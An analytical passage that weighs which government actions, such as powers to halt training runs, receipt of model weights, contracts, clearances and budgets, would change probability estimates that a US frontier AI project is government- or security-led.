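The power to halt a training run is the most informative sign, especially if the same agency also receives the weights. Having both would almost be enough to meet the definition of leading. Either alone should move the estimate less, because a civilian regulator that could stop dangerous training, for example, might never want a model of its own.

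Contracts are easy to observe but can be misread as evidence that an agency leads a project. When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic in early 2026, it signed a contract with OpenAI that *Mantic Monday*, a newsletter post on prediction markets, calls substantially similar. That contract gave officials no control over OpenAI's next training run, so it should barely change the estimate. A contract that paid for the run and let an officer suspend it would be far stronger evidence.

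Clearances are the weakest sign. The Defense Department already inspects secret sites for many other agencies, and a company might vet its researchers just to keep out foreign spies. Budget lines are more useful if the money is for training AI models. The administration's $46 billion request excludes training, so approving it unchanged would raise the security share more than the chance of a project.

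Some news would make a government-led project more likely but still lower the chance of a security-led one. Suppose Congress gave the energy secretary the power to stop frontier training and take a copy of the finished model. The chance of a government-led project might rise from 34% to 60%, while the chance that such a project would be security-led fell from 46% to 20%. The overall chance of a security-led project would then drop from 16% to 12%.

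The Super Intelligence Force's report, due in February 2027, is the next scheduled event that could change the estimate. According to Hindustan Times, the force's charter proposes studying whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Recommending such a law would strengthen supervision but leave the estimate roughly unchanged. A proposal to let officials stop training runs or take copies of models should raise the estimate, and the agency named in the proposal would determine which column of the table to use. The estimate for an allied coalition should rise if the British or Australian government gained a binding vote on a training run, or a copy of the weights that the US government could not disable.
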